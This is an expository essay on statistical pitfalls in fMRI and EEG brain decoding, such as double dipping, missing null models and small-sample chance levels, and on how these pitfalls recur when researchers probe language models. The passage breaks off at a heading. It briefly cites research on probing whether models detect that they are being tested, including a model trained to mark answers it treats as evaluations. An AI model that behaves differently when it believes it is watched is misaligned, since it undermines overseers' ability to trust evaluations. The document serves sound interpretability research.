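# Methodological Pitfalls of Brain Decoding and Their Recurrence in Reading Language Models

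## What do decoding a brain and reading a language model have in common?

Brain decoding uses statistical models, called decoders, to predict what a person is seeing, hearing or thinking about from a recording of their brain activity. Neuroscientists have trained decoders on brain scans since the early 2000s. This work has produced real discoveries but also a good number of false results, whose causes are now fairly well understood. Since about 2016, other researchers have trained similar models on the internal activity of artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, to learn what a network represents partway through its computation, which its output may not reveal. If the tools are alike, they may produce similar errors. Judging whether they do requires some knowledge of what each kind of recording contains and how a decoder uses it to make a prediction.

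### What the instruments record

Most of the early decoding work used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood rather than recording neurons. Blood vessels usually deliver more fresh blood to active brain tissue than it needs, and the scanner detects the surplus because blood with and without oxygen differs magnetically. The image consists of voxels, small cubes of tissue often about 3 mm to a side. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* estimates that each can hold a million or so brain cells. The response is also slow and faint. *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback* reports that the signal peaks five to six seconds after the activity begins, returns to baseline at 12 to 15 seconds, and usually changes by 0.5% to 1.5% outside the primary visual cortex.

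Such a change is harder to interpret in terms of neurons than the coloured maps suggest. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, drew on experiments that combined scanning with electrode recordings in monkeys. The signal followed a region's input and internal processing more than its output. In some cases the blood response was undiminished even though the neurons had stopped firing. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen consumption alongside the ordinary blood-oxygen (BOLD) signal in 40 people. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant change in signal, consumption changed in the opposite direction. A decoder can still use such a voxel, since it needs only a signal that differs reliably between conditions, but the signal alone doesn't justify describing the voxel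 as "more active".

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage directly through electrodes on the scalp and tracks changes far faster than fMRI can. But the skull and other tissue distort the signal. *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* (Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues, 2026) describes inferring the sources from scalp voltages as underdetermined, because many patterns of brain activity would produce the same voltages outside the brain.

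Intracranial recording avoids the skull by placing electrodes directly on or in the brain. Surgeons lay grids of electrodes on the surface or insert thin ones deeper, nearly always in people with drug-resistant epilepsy whose doctors need to find where the seizures start. Surface grids resolve activity at the scale of millimetres and milliseconds, according to *The Potential of Stereotactic-EEG for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, and generally stay in place for one to two weeks. An electrode contact usually picks up a large population of neurons across several cubic millimetres, though *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* notes that microwires can isolate single cells. The parts of the brain that the electrodes cover depend on the patient's medical needs.

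### Faces against houses

Treder (2020), in *MVPA-Light*, explains decoding through an imaginary experiment on faces and houses, and with some invented numbers it will serve here. A volunteer in a scanner looks at 80 pictures, 40 of faces and 40 of houses. For each picture, or trial, the researcher takes the signal from 100 voxels. A trial thus yields a pattern, which is a list of 100 numbers, and a label, "face" or "house". A linear decoder multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant:

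score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀ + *b*

A positive score counts as "face" and a negative score as "house". Training searches for weights that put as many labelled trials as possible on the correct side. The weights combine many small differences, so no single voxel has to separate faces from houses well. The older method of testing one voxel at a time misses such patterns, though Treder points out that it is better at locating an effect in the brain.

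The decoder has 101 adjustable numbers and only 80 trials to fit, so it can almost always sort those trials perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Researchers therefore have to score it on held-out data, trials that played no part in the training. Because scans are expensive, they make the most of a small dataset by using cross-validation. They might divide the 80 trials into ten groups of eight, train on nine groups, test on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been the test set once.

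Say the decoder gets 56 of the 80 test trials right, an accuracy of 70%. Chance is 50%, but a decoder that guessed at random would score between roughly 39% and 61% in 95 of 100 such experiments. So 70% is decent evidence that the voxels carry information about the pictures, but 57% would not be. In *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016) ran cross-validation on many real datasets and found typical confidence intervals of 10%. They advise holding out 10% to 20% of the data in repeated random splits, rather than a single trial at a time, a then popular method that gave unstable estimates.

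The method works only if the test data are independent of the training data. Scans taken close together in time resemble one another regardless of the picture shown, so Varoquaux and colleagues recommend holding out whole sessions or whole people. Tuning can also break independence, because a researcher who tries twenty versions of a decoder and reports the best test score has used the test data to choose the version. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the settings in an inner loop and measuring accuracy in an outer loop, on data the inner loop never used.

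### From brain scans to the first probes

Engineers had classified EEG signals since at least the 1980s to let people control computers. An fMRI experiment by Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), reported in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, made decoding popular among people who study the mind. Six people looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images. The researchers split each person's data into odd and even runs (a run is one continuous stretch of scanning). Without training a classifier, they checked whether the pattern for chairs in the even runs correlated better with the pattern for chairs in the odd runs than with the pattern for another category, such as shoes. This method picked the correct category in 96% of such pairwise comparisons, and in 94% when they left out all the voxels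 that responded most strongly to either category of the pair. Neuroscientists had mostly looked for the regions that respond most to faces or to places, but in this experiment the weaker responses elsewhere carried nearly as much information.

Cox and Savoy (2003), in *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"*, trained classifiers in the modern sense. The classifiers distinguished ten categories of object from 20 seconds of data at a time, and those trained in one session did equally well on scans of the same person taken more than a week later.

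Then Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, decoded the orientation of a striped pattern, which fMRI seemed too coarse to capture. In monkeys, the columns of cells that prefer a given orientation are only 0.3 to 0.5 mm wide, so a 3 mm voxel blends many of them. Kamitani and Tong guessed that the blend would be slightly uneven, leaving each voxel with a weak bias, and that a decoder could pool these biases. Their decoder used 400 voxels from the early visual areas to predict which of eight orientations a person was viewing, and its infrequent errors were mostly neighbouring orientations. They tested it on each run after training it on all the others.

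Their second experiment did more for the field's reputation. They trained the decoder on single gratings, then applied it while people looked at two overlapping gratings and attended to one. The picture was the same whichever grating people attended to, yet the decoder identified the attended one with an accuracy approaching 80%, where chance was 50%. Kamitani and Tong called this "mind-reading". They argued for keeping to linear decoders, however, because a flexible nonlinear decoder can compute the orientation of stripes from the raw pixels of an image. Its success on brain data might therefore reflect its own computation instead of the brain's. A linear decoder cannot compute orientation from raw pixels.

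Work on artificial networks, which several groups began to decode in 2016, shows the same preference for linear methods. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) called their decoders probes and compared them to thermometers, placed at many points in a network without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the input was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% after the last block of layers. No layer can add information about the picture that the layer before it lacked, but the category becomes easier for a linear classifier to extract with depth. Alain and Bengio also probed a small network for handwritten digits before any training. Its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a good probe score does not have to come from anything the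 network has learned.

### Inside a language model

In a simple artificial network each layer takes the numbers produced by the previous layer, multiplies them by weights, adds constants and applies a nonlinear function, as Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, set out. The transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, keeps these ingredients but connects them differently. It first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer reads these vectors, computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

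*h*(next layer) = *h*(this layer) + update

This running total is called the residual stream. Part of each update, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the rest transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per position; current models are far larger. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, information from an early layer can survive to a late one. A researcher can copy the vector at any point along the way.

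A linear probe on that vector is

*p* = softmax(*W h* + *b*)

where *h* holds the activations, *W* has one row of weights for each label, *b* is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. With two labels this comes down to the weighted sum from the faces and houses, with 768 activations in place of 100 voxels. The labels might be "true statement" and "false statement".

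Two other kinds of readout don't need a predefined list of labels. One of them, the lens, maps an intermediate activation onto the model's vocabulary and returns a ranked list of words. For instance, halfway through a sentence about the capital of France, "Paris" might be at the top of the list before the model has produced the word.

A verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in sentences or answers questions about them. It can express things that no single word or label would capture. But it is also trained to write plausible text, so some of its output may come from its own training rather than from the activations.

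A language model's activations are much better recordings than anything a neuroscientist has. They are exact and complete, and researchers can collect them for a million prompts. Even so, both fields face the same problem of working out what a successful readout means.

### Decoders, encoders and the purpose of a probe

A decoder predicts a feature of the stimulus from brain activity, while an encoder predicts the activity from the feature. Suppose one voxel in a region of 100 separates faces from houses perfectly and the other 99 respond equally to both. A decoder will score 100%, but an encoder that predicts each voxel from the label will fail on 99 of them. The two methods therefore give very different impressions of how much the region has to do with faces.

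Neuroscientists have long used both encoding and decoding models, but in 2021 nearly all probes of artificial networks were decoders. That year, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky set out in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* what the newer field could learn from neuroscience. They discuss five goals a study might have and argue that the goal should determine the probe's direction (encoding or decoding) and its expressivity, meaning how complicated a mapping it may learn.

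The most basic goal is to find out whether a feature can be predicted from the activity at all. A decoder of unlimited complexity suits this goal, but its success doesn't show whether the network uses the feature. It also can't distinguish one layer from another, because a powerful enough probe will extract from most layers whatever it can extract from one.

They favour an encoder for comparing two descriptions of the activity, such as the sounds of words and their grammar. Both descriptions may be decodable, but the one that explains more of the variation in the activity is probably closer to what the system represents. The comparison has to be fair, though. A list of every letter in a sentence would almost certainly explain more of the variation than a list of grammatical labels, but it would reveal little about the network.

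Probes can also guide experiments on cause and effect. The researcher uses a probe to find a pattern linked to the feature, then removes or alters the pattern and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. The probe can predict the feature from the network's activity or the activity from the feature, and it can have any level of complexity.

To test whether later stages of the system could easily use a feature, Ivanova and colleagues recommend a decoder that imitates such a stage. Researchers conventionally use a linear decoder for this. Ivanova and colleagues consider that convention poorly justified, because the vast majority of steps between layers in language networks are nonlinear, and they ask researchers to justify whatever restriction they place on the decoder. One alternative is to measure how complex a mapping the feature requires.

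The last goal is to discover how the system organises its representations. The hypothesis is then about the form of the mapping, which can run in either direction, and a finding is more interesting when a simpler probe succeeds. One example is the steady rise in linear separability that Alain and Bengio saw.

The list is useful partly because it makes a common mistake easy to spot. A researcher trains a decoder that can only show that a feature is predictable, then writes as if it had shown that the network uses that feature. Brain decoding studies have made this mistake and several others, each of which could also occur in research on language models.

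| Failure | In brain decoding | Possible form in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Circular analysis | The same scans serve to choose the voxels and to score the decoder | The same prompts serve to choose the layer and to score the probe |
| Missing null model | Nobody runs the analysis on data with nothing to find | Nobody runs the readout on an untrained network |
| Confound | Head movement differs along with the target | Wording, length or topic differs along with the target |
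| Narrow stimulus set | The result holds only for the pictures or people in the study | The result holds only for one dataset or style of prompt |
| Decodability taken for use | A region carries information that the brain may not draw on | A layer carries information that may not affect the output |
| Reverse inference | An active region stands as proof of a mental state | A word from a lens stands as proof of a thought |
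| Contribution of the generator | An image or text generator supplies detail that the scan lacks | A verbalizer supplies detail that the activations lack |
| Overselling | A limited result becomes "mind reading" | A limited readout becomes "what the model is thinking" |

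## How does selecting and testing on the same data produce false results?

Circular analysis, also called double dipping, means using the same data to choose what to analyse and to measure the result. Noise in the data influences the choice, and the same noise then affects the measurement. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a statistical review, traces worries about the practice to the 1940s and describes it as still common in several sciences, including neuroscience. One reason it persists is that both steps look reasonable. A brain scan contains tens of thousands of voxels, most of them irrelevant to any given question, so researchers have to choose some, and measuring the effect in those voxels is the obvious next step.

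### Ten voxels from pure noise

Suppose a researcher scans 16 people, gives each an anxiety questionnaire, and looks for voxels whose activity rises or falls with the anxiety score. Each scan covers 10,000 voxels, and their activity is random noise, independent from voxel to voxel. For each voxel, the researcher computes the correlation *r* between activity and anxiety across the 16 people. The true correlation is zero in every voxel, but with only 16 people, the computed values scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.26.

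The researcher keeps the voxels with *p* below 0.001 (two-sided), which means that chance alone would produce so large a correlation, positive or negative, less than once in a thousand tries. Out of 10,000 voxels, about ten will pass. The smallest correlation that can pass follows from the number of people, *n*:

*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *n* − 2) = 4.14 / √(4.14² + 14) ≈ 0.74

Here 4.14 is the value of the test statistic *t* that corresponds to *p* = 0.001 with 16 people. So all ten voxels have correlations with anxiety of at least 0.74 in size, and about 0.78 on average. The threshold set that minimum before any data were collected. If the researcher averages the activity of the five or so voxels with positive correlations, the correlation rises to roughly 0.94, because the voxels' separate noise partly cancels.

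With a stricter threshold that corrects for the 10,000 tests, usually no voxel would pass. Any voxel that did pass by chance would have a correlation of nearly 0.9, so the stricter threshold produces fewer false findings but makes each one look stronger.

Testing on independent data removes the effect. If the researcher scans the same people again and looks only at the same ten voxels, the new noise did not affect which voxels were chosen, so the ten correlations scatter around zero, mostly between −0.5 and 0.5. But real brains also differ from one another in lasting ways. A voxel may happen to be more active in the anxious members of this particular group, and a second scan of the same group would show the same correlation. The researcher would have to scan new people to discover that it was due to chance.

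### Correlations too high to be true

Published studies contained many correlations of this size. Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams (2003) had reported one of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, in 13 people. Sander and colleagues (2005) had reported 0.96 for proneness to anxiety. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, argued that such values were higher than the instruments should allow. A measure that doesn't agree well with itself on repetition can't agree well with anything else:

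observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

They put the reliability of personality questionnaires at up to 0.8 and that of voxel measurements at up to 0.7. Even a perfect relationship would then appear as a correlation of about 0.74. (It is a coincidence that the threshold in the example above has the same value.)

To find out where the higher values came from, they collected 55 articles containing 274 significant correlations and asked the research teams about their methods. Of the 53 that answered, 28 had, like the imaginary researcher, selected voxels for their correlation with the trait and then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels.

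The bias can also create a difference between groups. Takahashi and colleagues (2006) found that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and at −0.03 in women. But they had picked the spot in the insula for its correlation in men, so the selection inflated only the men's figure. Vul and colleagues point out that random data could have produced the same contrast.

Some of the criticised researchers objected strongly. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, defended the usual procedure as a valid single-step test. They argued that the whole-brain search establishes that a region is related to the trait, and that the correlation reported afterwards only describes what the search found. Nichols and Poline (2009), in their *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called Vul et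 al.'s argument overstated and complained that it cast suspicion on sound methods of inference.

In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected search of the whole brain is a legitimate way to find regions with some correlation. They also noted that none of the commentators denied that the published correlations were inflated. The two sides still disagreed about whether anyone had treated those values as estimates of strength, and Vul and colleagues had the better evidence. Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute (2005), for instance, had written that activity in one region accounted for 74% of the variance in how accurately people sense their own bodies, against 16% for a questionnaire, even though only the brain figure came from a circular analysis.

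Lieberman and colleagues fairly objected that the simulation in the original critique used 10 people, whereas the average study had 18, and with 18 people noise seldom yields a correlation of 0.8. According to the reply, the studies reporting such values had 12 people on average and never more than 16. In its final count, 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 came from circular analyses.

The size of the inflation in a given study is unknown until someone reanalyses the data. In 2009 Vul and colleagues knew of only one such reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56. The lower correlation is still substantial, but it explains 31% of the variance instead of 66%.

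### Decoding random numbers

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that a decoder scored on held-out data can still produce false results if that data was also used to select its voxels. They used scans of people who looked at objects of several categories and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They looked in the inferior temporal cortex, which helps us recognise objects, and used all the runs to select every voxel that distinguished any two conditions. They then trained a decoder on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. It identified both the category and the task with over 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

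Then the researchers ran the same analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. They had selected the voxels before splitting the data, so the selection favoured voxels that, by luck, had responded similarly in the odd and even runs. When they repeated the analysis with a selection independent of the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, and accuracy for the category fell to about 75%. One of the two original findings was therefore false and the other was real but exaggerated, and the researchers could not have told which was which from the original scores.

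A rigorous selection test doesn't solve the problem either. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located it by comparing A with D, fully correcting for the number of tests, and then tested whether it responded more to A than to B. This second test gave false positives 20% of the time instead of the expected 5%. The selected region was active, but noise determined which voxels at its edges were included, and the comparison of A with D selected those in which noise had raised the response to A.

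Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 to see how common such analyses were. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 (14%) gave too little detail to judge. The distortion may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim, so they didn't conclude that the 57 papers were wrong. But they worried about incentives, because circularity makes results look cleaner and closer to the hypothesis, which appeals to both authors and journals.

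Their rule is that selection does no harm if the selection criterion would be statistically independent of the result when there is no real effect. Choosing the amygdala from an anatomical image meets this condition. Selecting voxels for a strong average response to A and B together, and then testing the difference between A and B, may or may not meet it, depending on the design. If the experiment has fewer trials of B, the average for B is noisier, and the selection will favour voxels in which noise happened to raise B. Where researchers can't demonstrate independence, they should select on one part of the data and test on another. Cross-validation is fine if they redo the selection from scratch in every fold.

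### The suicide study

In a 2017 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Marcel Just and colleagues scanned the brains of 17 young people with suicidal thoughts and 17 without while presenting a list of words. They reported that a classifier could assign 31 of the 34 people (91%) to the right group. They tested it by cross-validation, leaving out one person at a time.

According to Verstynen and Kording (2023), in *Overfitting to 'predict' suicidal ideation*, information about the held-out person leaked in when the classifier's inputs were selected. The final classifier used 6 of the 30 words and 5 of about 25 brain regions. The original paper described a stepwise search for the words and regions that gave the highest accuracy, and Verstynen and Kording could see no way to arrive at one fixed set without using all 34 people. The person left out therefore affected the classifier's inputs, though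 not its weights. An earlier step, which picked clusters of voxels with stable responses, excluded that person and was sound.

There were about 12 billion possible classifiers for 34 people. Six words can be chosen from 30 in 593,775 ways, and the five regions, two from about 11 in the suicidal group and three from about 14 in the control group, can be chosen in about 20,000 ways. A stepwise search tries only a tiny fraction of these combinations, but it moves towards the ones that suit these particular people.

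Just's team had shared its data and much of its code, but not the selection code, so the location of the leak has to be inferred from the written description. Verstynen and Kording tested this inference by running the shared classifier with and without the selected words and regions.

| Words | Regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 selected by the original study | 5 selected by the original study | 91% |
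| All 30 | 5 selected by the original study | 59% |
| 6 selected by the original study | All stable regions | 65% |
| All 30 | All stable regions | 41% |

Only the last version is free of circularity, and it does no better than guessing. Leave-one-out scores can drop below 50% when there is no signal, because removing a person leaves the other group in the majority. Verstynen and Kording also tried a standard stepwise search, which picked one word, "vitality", and two regions, only one of which was in the original set. It scored 32%. This search was also circular, so circularity doesn't guarantee a high score.

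The correction took years. Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* reports that other researchers questioned the small sample soon after publication. Verstynen wrote to Just's team in April 2020, and he and Kording sent their critique to the journal that summer. Simon Eickhoff and colleagues published another critique in 2021, which Just's team rebutted. In April 2023 the journal published Verstynen and Kording's critique, and Just and colleagues retracted the paper, saying they would try again with new data. While revising their response, they had confirmed that the stepwise method overestimated the accuracy because it tuned the classifier's features to that one dataset. Brain scans might still reveal suicidal thoughts, but this study no longer provides evidence that they can. Verstynen told Retraction Watch that a lot of studies from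 the same period probably have similar problems.

### Choosing a layer

Researchers who probe a language model similarly choose a layer, a token position, the wording of a prompt, and often the threshold above which a probe's score counts as a detection. Some also choose among features, which are directions in the activations that researchers treat as separate concepts.

Reporting the best of many test scores can make useless probes look accurate, especially when the test set is small. Probes that have learned nothing, tested on 200 prompts with two equally common labels, will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If a researcher tries 32 layers and reports the best test score, it will be about 57%. Trying ten token positions at each layer raises it to about 60%, and picking the best of 16,000 features gives about 64%. With 10,000 test prompts, all these figures fall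 to between 51% and 52%. The calculation assumes that the scores are independent, which overstates the problem for layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and neighbouring layers therefore share much of their content.

So the inflation from choosing a layer should usually be modest, though direct measurements are hard to find. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) made one in *Character Information in Language Models*, which probed 16 models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. They had 800 examples for each task and probed 12 layers of each model. For each test fold, they chose the layer using the other folds, then compared the score at that layer with the best score across layers. The best score was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points higher, depending on the task. A bias of that size wouldn't make chance performance look impressive, but it could determine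 which of two methods scores higher when they are a point apart.

The inflation will be small where many layers work about equally well. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) probed a model before it attempted 444 programming tasks, to predict whether its code would pass the tests. The probe was scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All eight layers examined scored between 0.873 and 0.878 in cross-validation. Di Cicco still chose the layer by nested cross-validation, which selected each of the eight at least twice over 50 splits of the data.

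In other studies the choice matters more. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a 2026 paper on whether models represent that someone is testing them, reports the best and average AUROC across layers for many models. For the 2-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 2, the best of 25 layers reached 0.67 and the average was 0.50. The signal may be confined to a few layers, as the paper suggests, but the highest of 25 noisy scores would also exceed their average by chance. Testing the best layer on new prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

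The selection rule affects the main comparison in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026). Mishra and colleagues trained probes to recognise correct medical answers written in textbook style, then tested them on the same facts in three other styles, such as clinical notes. For each style, they reported the layer that did best on that style's own test set, and AUROC fell by an average of 0.095. When they chose one layer without using the test results, the average drop was 0.160. Not all of this difference is inflation, since a single layer can't adapt to each style. But they used a fixed layer for their tests on two other collections of exam questions, where AUROC fell by 0.12 and 0.21. They conclude that changing the collection can reduce AUROC about twice as much as changing the style, but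 this contrast mostly disappears if the layer for the style tests is also chosen without using the test results.

Measurements are even harder to find for the inflation caused by choosing token positions, features, prompts or thresholds. Feature selection deserves the most suspicion, because a researcher may search through as many features as there are voxels in a brain scan.

### Fixing the choice beforehand

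Several studies from 2026 choose which parts of a model to use without using the test data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes choosing among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training set alone. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) chooses the layer for each dataset based on results from the other datasets. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) selects attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, on one set of prompts and measures their effect on another set with different names and sentence templates.

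Researchers can also choose layers without using labels. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, used activations from the layer two-thirds of the way through each model to estimate its uncertainty. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to add a section sign to its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test. They then checked whether probes and lenses could predict the sign from earlier activations. For the lens, they averaged over layers 24 to 58, a range taken from previous research. For the probes, they chose layers using labels from the original model, before the special training. No method predicted the sign reliably. Ten probes and 22 lens readouts at 11 points in the text gave them 352 scores for each set of prompts, and a researcher who reported only the highest could easily have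 claimed success. However, if the signal was present in only a few layers, averaging the lens over 35 of them may have diluted it.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) shows how much can still depend on researchers' judgement even under strict rules. Ni and Zou asked whether models that abandon a correct answer when other agents unanimously state a wrong one still carry the fact behind the original answer in their activations. They mainly used the Jacobian lens, which accounts for how later layers transform an activation on average, and compared it with the simpler logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to the activation. For each model, they used a development set to fix the layers, the categories of fact and the threshold, and recorded these choices before running the test on facts about other entities.

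On the development set, though, Ni and Zou had to revise the rules several times. The planned threshold, that the right word should be among the lens's top 10, selected no layers in the first model, so they changed it to the top 100. In a larger model the rule selected just one layer, where the two lenses performed equally, so they wrote a new rule that favours layers where the Jacobian lens does better. They disclose these changes, which couldn't tune the results to the test facts because those facts played no part in them. But in the models that used the new rule, the test can show only that the Jacobian lens keeps its advantage after a model gives in, because the rule had already selected for that advantage.

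### Naming a neuron from its top examples

Circularity can also arise without any score, when a researcher decides what part of a network represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. A researcher using any one of three datasets could have confidently labeled neuron 221, but the texts that activated it most followed a different pattern in each. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people pulling documents and other objects out of bags and pockets.

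To find out how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. But they also found a pattern in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, an arbitrary weighted sum of neurons that nobody would expect to represent a concept. Across four datasets, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

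This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the ten that lie furthest along any direction are likely to come from the same neighbourhood and have something in common. Each dataset occupies its own region, so a different dataset supplies a different neighbourhood. The reasoning is circular because the same ten sentences both suggest the label and serve as the evidence for it. Some directions did have a more general meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked pairs of neurons and words for a steady trend, in which the word became more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Between 23% and 30% of the pairs showed a trend in a single dataset, but only 7.4% showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia sentences.

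Their remedy is to test a label on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly does this by taking its top examples from a large mixture of text sources and checking that each set of examples includes at least two sources. It also concentrates on neurons that promote a particular next word, whose behaviour should vary less with context. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still mislead if it responded most strongly in only one kind of text.

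## What score would a system with nothing to find produce?

A decoder's score is hard to interpret without knowing what the same analysis would produce with nothing to find. Researchers often assume this baseline is chance, such as 50% for two equally common labels. They can instead measure it by running the whole analysis on a null model, a system known to lack the property in question, such as the dead fish that is neuroscience's most famous example.

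### The salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. Their article, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, describes an otherwise ordinary analysis. They compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, and looked for groups of at least three voxels with *p* below 0.001. They found an 81 mm³ group in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column.

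At that threshold, about 130 of the 130,000 voxels in a typical scan will pass by chance even if none responds to the task. Requiring several voxels to pass together removes fewer of these false positives than one might expect, because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, and researchers usually smooth the images, which spreads the noise across more voxels.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that would give 0.05 / 130,000, or about 0.0000004, which is too strict for brain scans because neighbouring voxels aren't independent tests. Bennett and colleagues used two milder methods. One accounts for the image's smoothness and limits the probability of any false positive to 5%. The other limits the expected share of false positives among the reported voxels to 5%. Neither method found any active voxels in the salmon, even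 when the limits were relaxed to 25%.

All the major analysis packages already offered corrections for multiple comparisons. Yet in the five journals that Bennett and colleagues checked for 2008, only 60% to 75% of the fMRI papers used one, and at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers did. Failing to correct is a separate problem from circular selection, which exaggerates the effect in the voxels that pass the threshold. The same problem can arise in searches through a language model's features.

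### Twenty-six out of forty

A decoder that combines all the voxels into one prediction needs only one test, but a useless decoder can still score well above chance when there are few trials. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated 100 sets of random numbers, divided each at random into classes, and trained three common types of classifier on them. With fewer than 100 samples, accuracy sometimes reached 70% for two classes and 50% for four, where chance is 50% and 25%. They saw similar deviations from chance in real brain recordings made before any stimulus appeared. Changing the number of cross-validation folds or repeating the procedure didn't help.

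For two equally likely classes, the probability that pure guessing gets at least *k* of *n* trials right is

P(at least *k* correct) = [C(*n*, *k*) + C(*n*, *k* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. With 40 trials, the probability of 25 or more correct answers is 0.077, and the probability of 26 or more is 0.040. A decoder therefore has to get 26 right, or 65%, before *p* falls below 0.05. Combrisson and Jerbi's look-up table lists 62.5% for this case, but that is the score to exceed, and a reader who treats it as the pass mark will accept a *p* of 0.077. With 500 trials, anything above 53.6% is enough.

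Multiple comparisons increase the chance of a false positive. If a researcher tests 20 independent brain regions with 40 trials each, and none of them contains a real signal, there is still a 56% chance that at least one region will produce at least 26 correct answers.

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but in brain data they seldom are. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) calculated that with 100 independent samples, chance alone would put the measured accuracy up to about 7 points away from the true accuracy. He and his colleagues had already found a larger margin, 10 points, in real brain data. Across 642 studies, mostly from published reviews, the median number of samples was 89.

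Varoquaux also made a null model from Haxby's 2001 scans. He took one person's responses to faces and places and swapped the two labels in every second session, so that no decoder should have been able to beat 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard versions of the analysis, varying such things as the classifier and the amount of smoothing. The scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but some reached 71% with only four. Selective reporting of such scores may help explain why published accuracies tend to be higher in smaller studies, though larger groups of people are also more varied and may be harder to decode.

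### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures the baseline on the researcher's own data. The researcher shuffles the labels among the trials, reruns the entire analysis, including any selection of voxels, and records the score. Repeating this 99 times gives 99 scores from data with the same noise and the same number of trials, but with no real link between the labels and the brain activity. If the true labels score higher than all 99, *p* is 0.01.

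The shuffling has to preserve the structure of the experiment. If scans from the same run resemble one another, it is safer to shuffle labels only within runs. In Combrisson and Jerbi's random data, the thresholds from 10,000 permutations were close to those from the formula and slightly stricter for small samples. In real data the two can differ more, and the permutation test is better because it makes fewer assumptions. But it is slow, and a rough literature search by Varoquaux suggested that only about 15% of fMRI decoding studies used it.

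### Control tasks for probes

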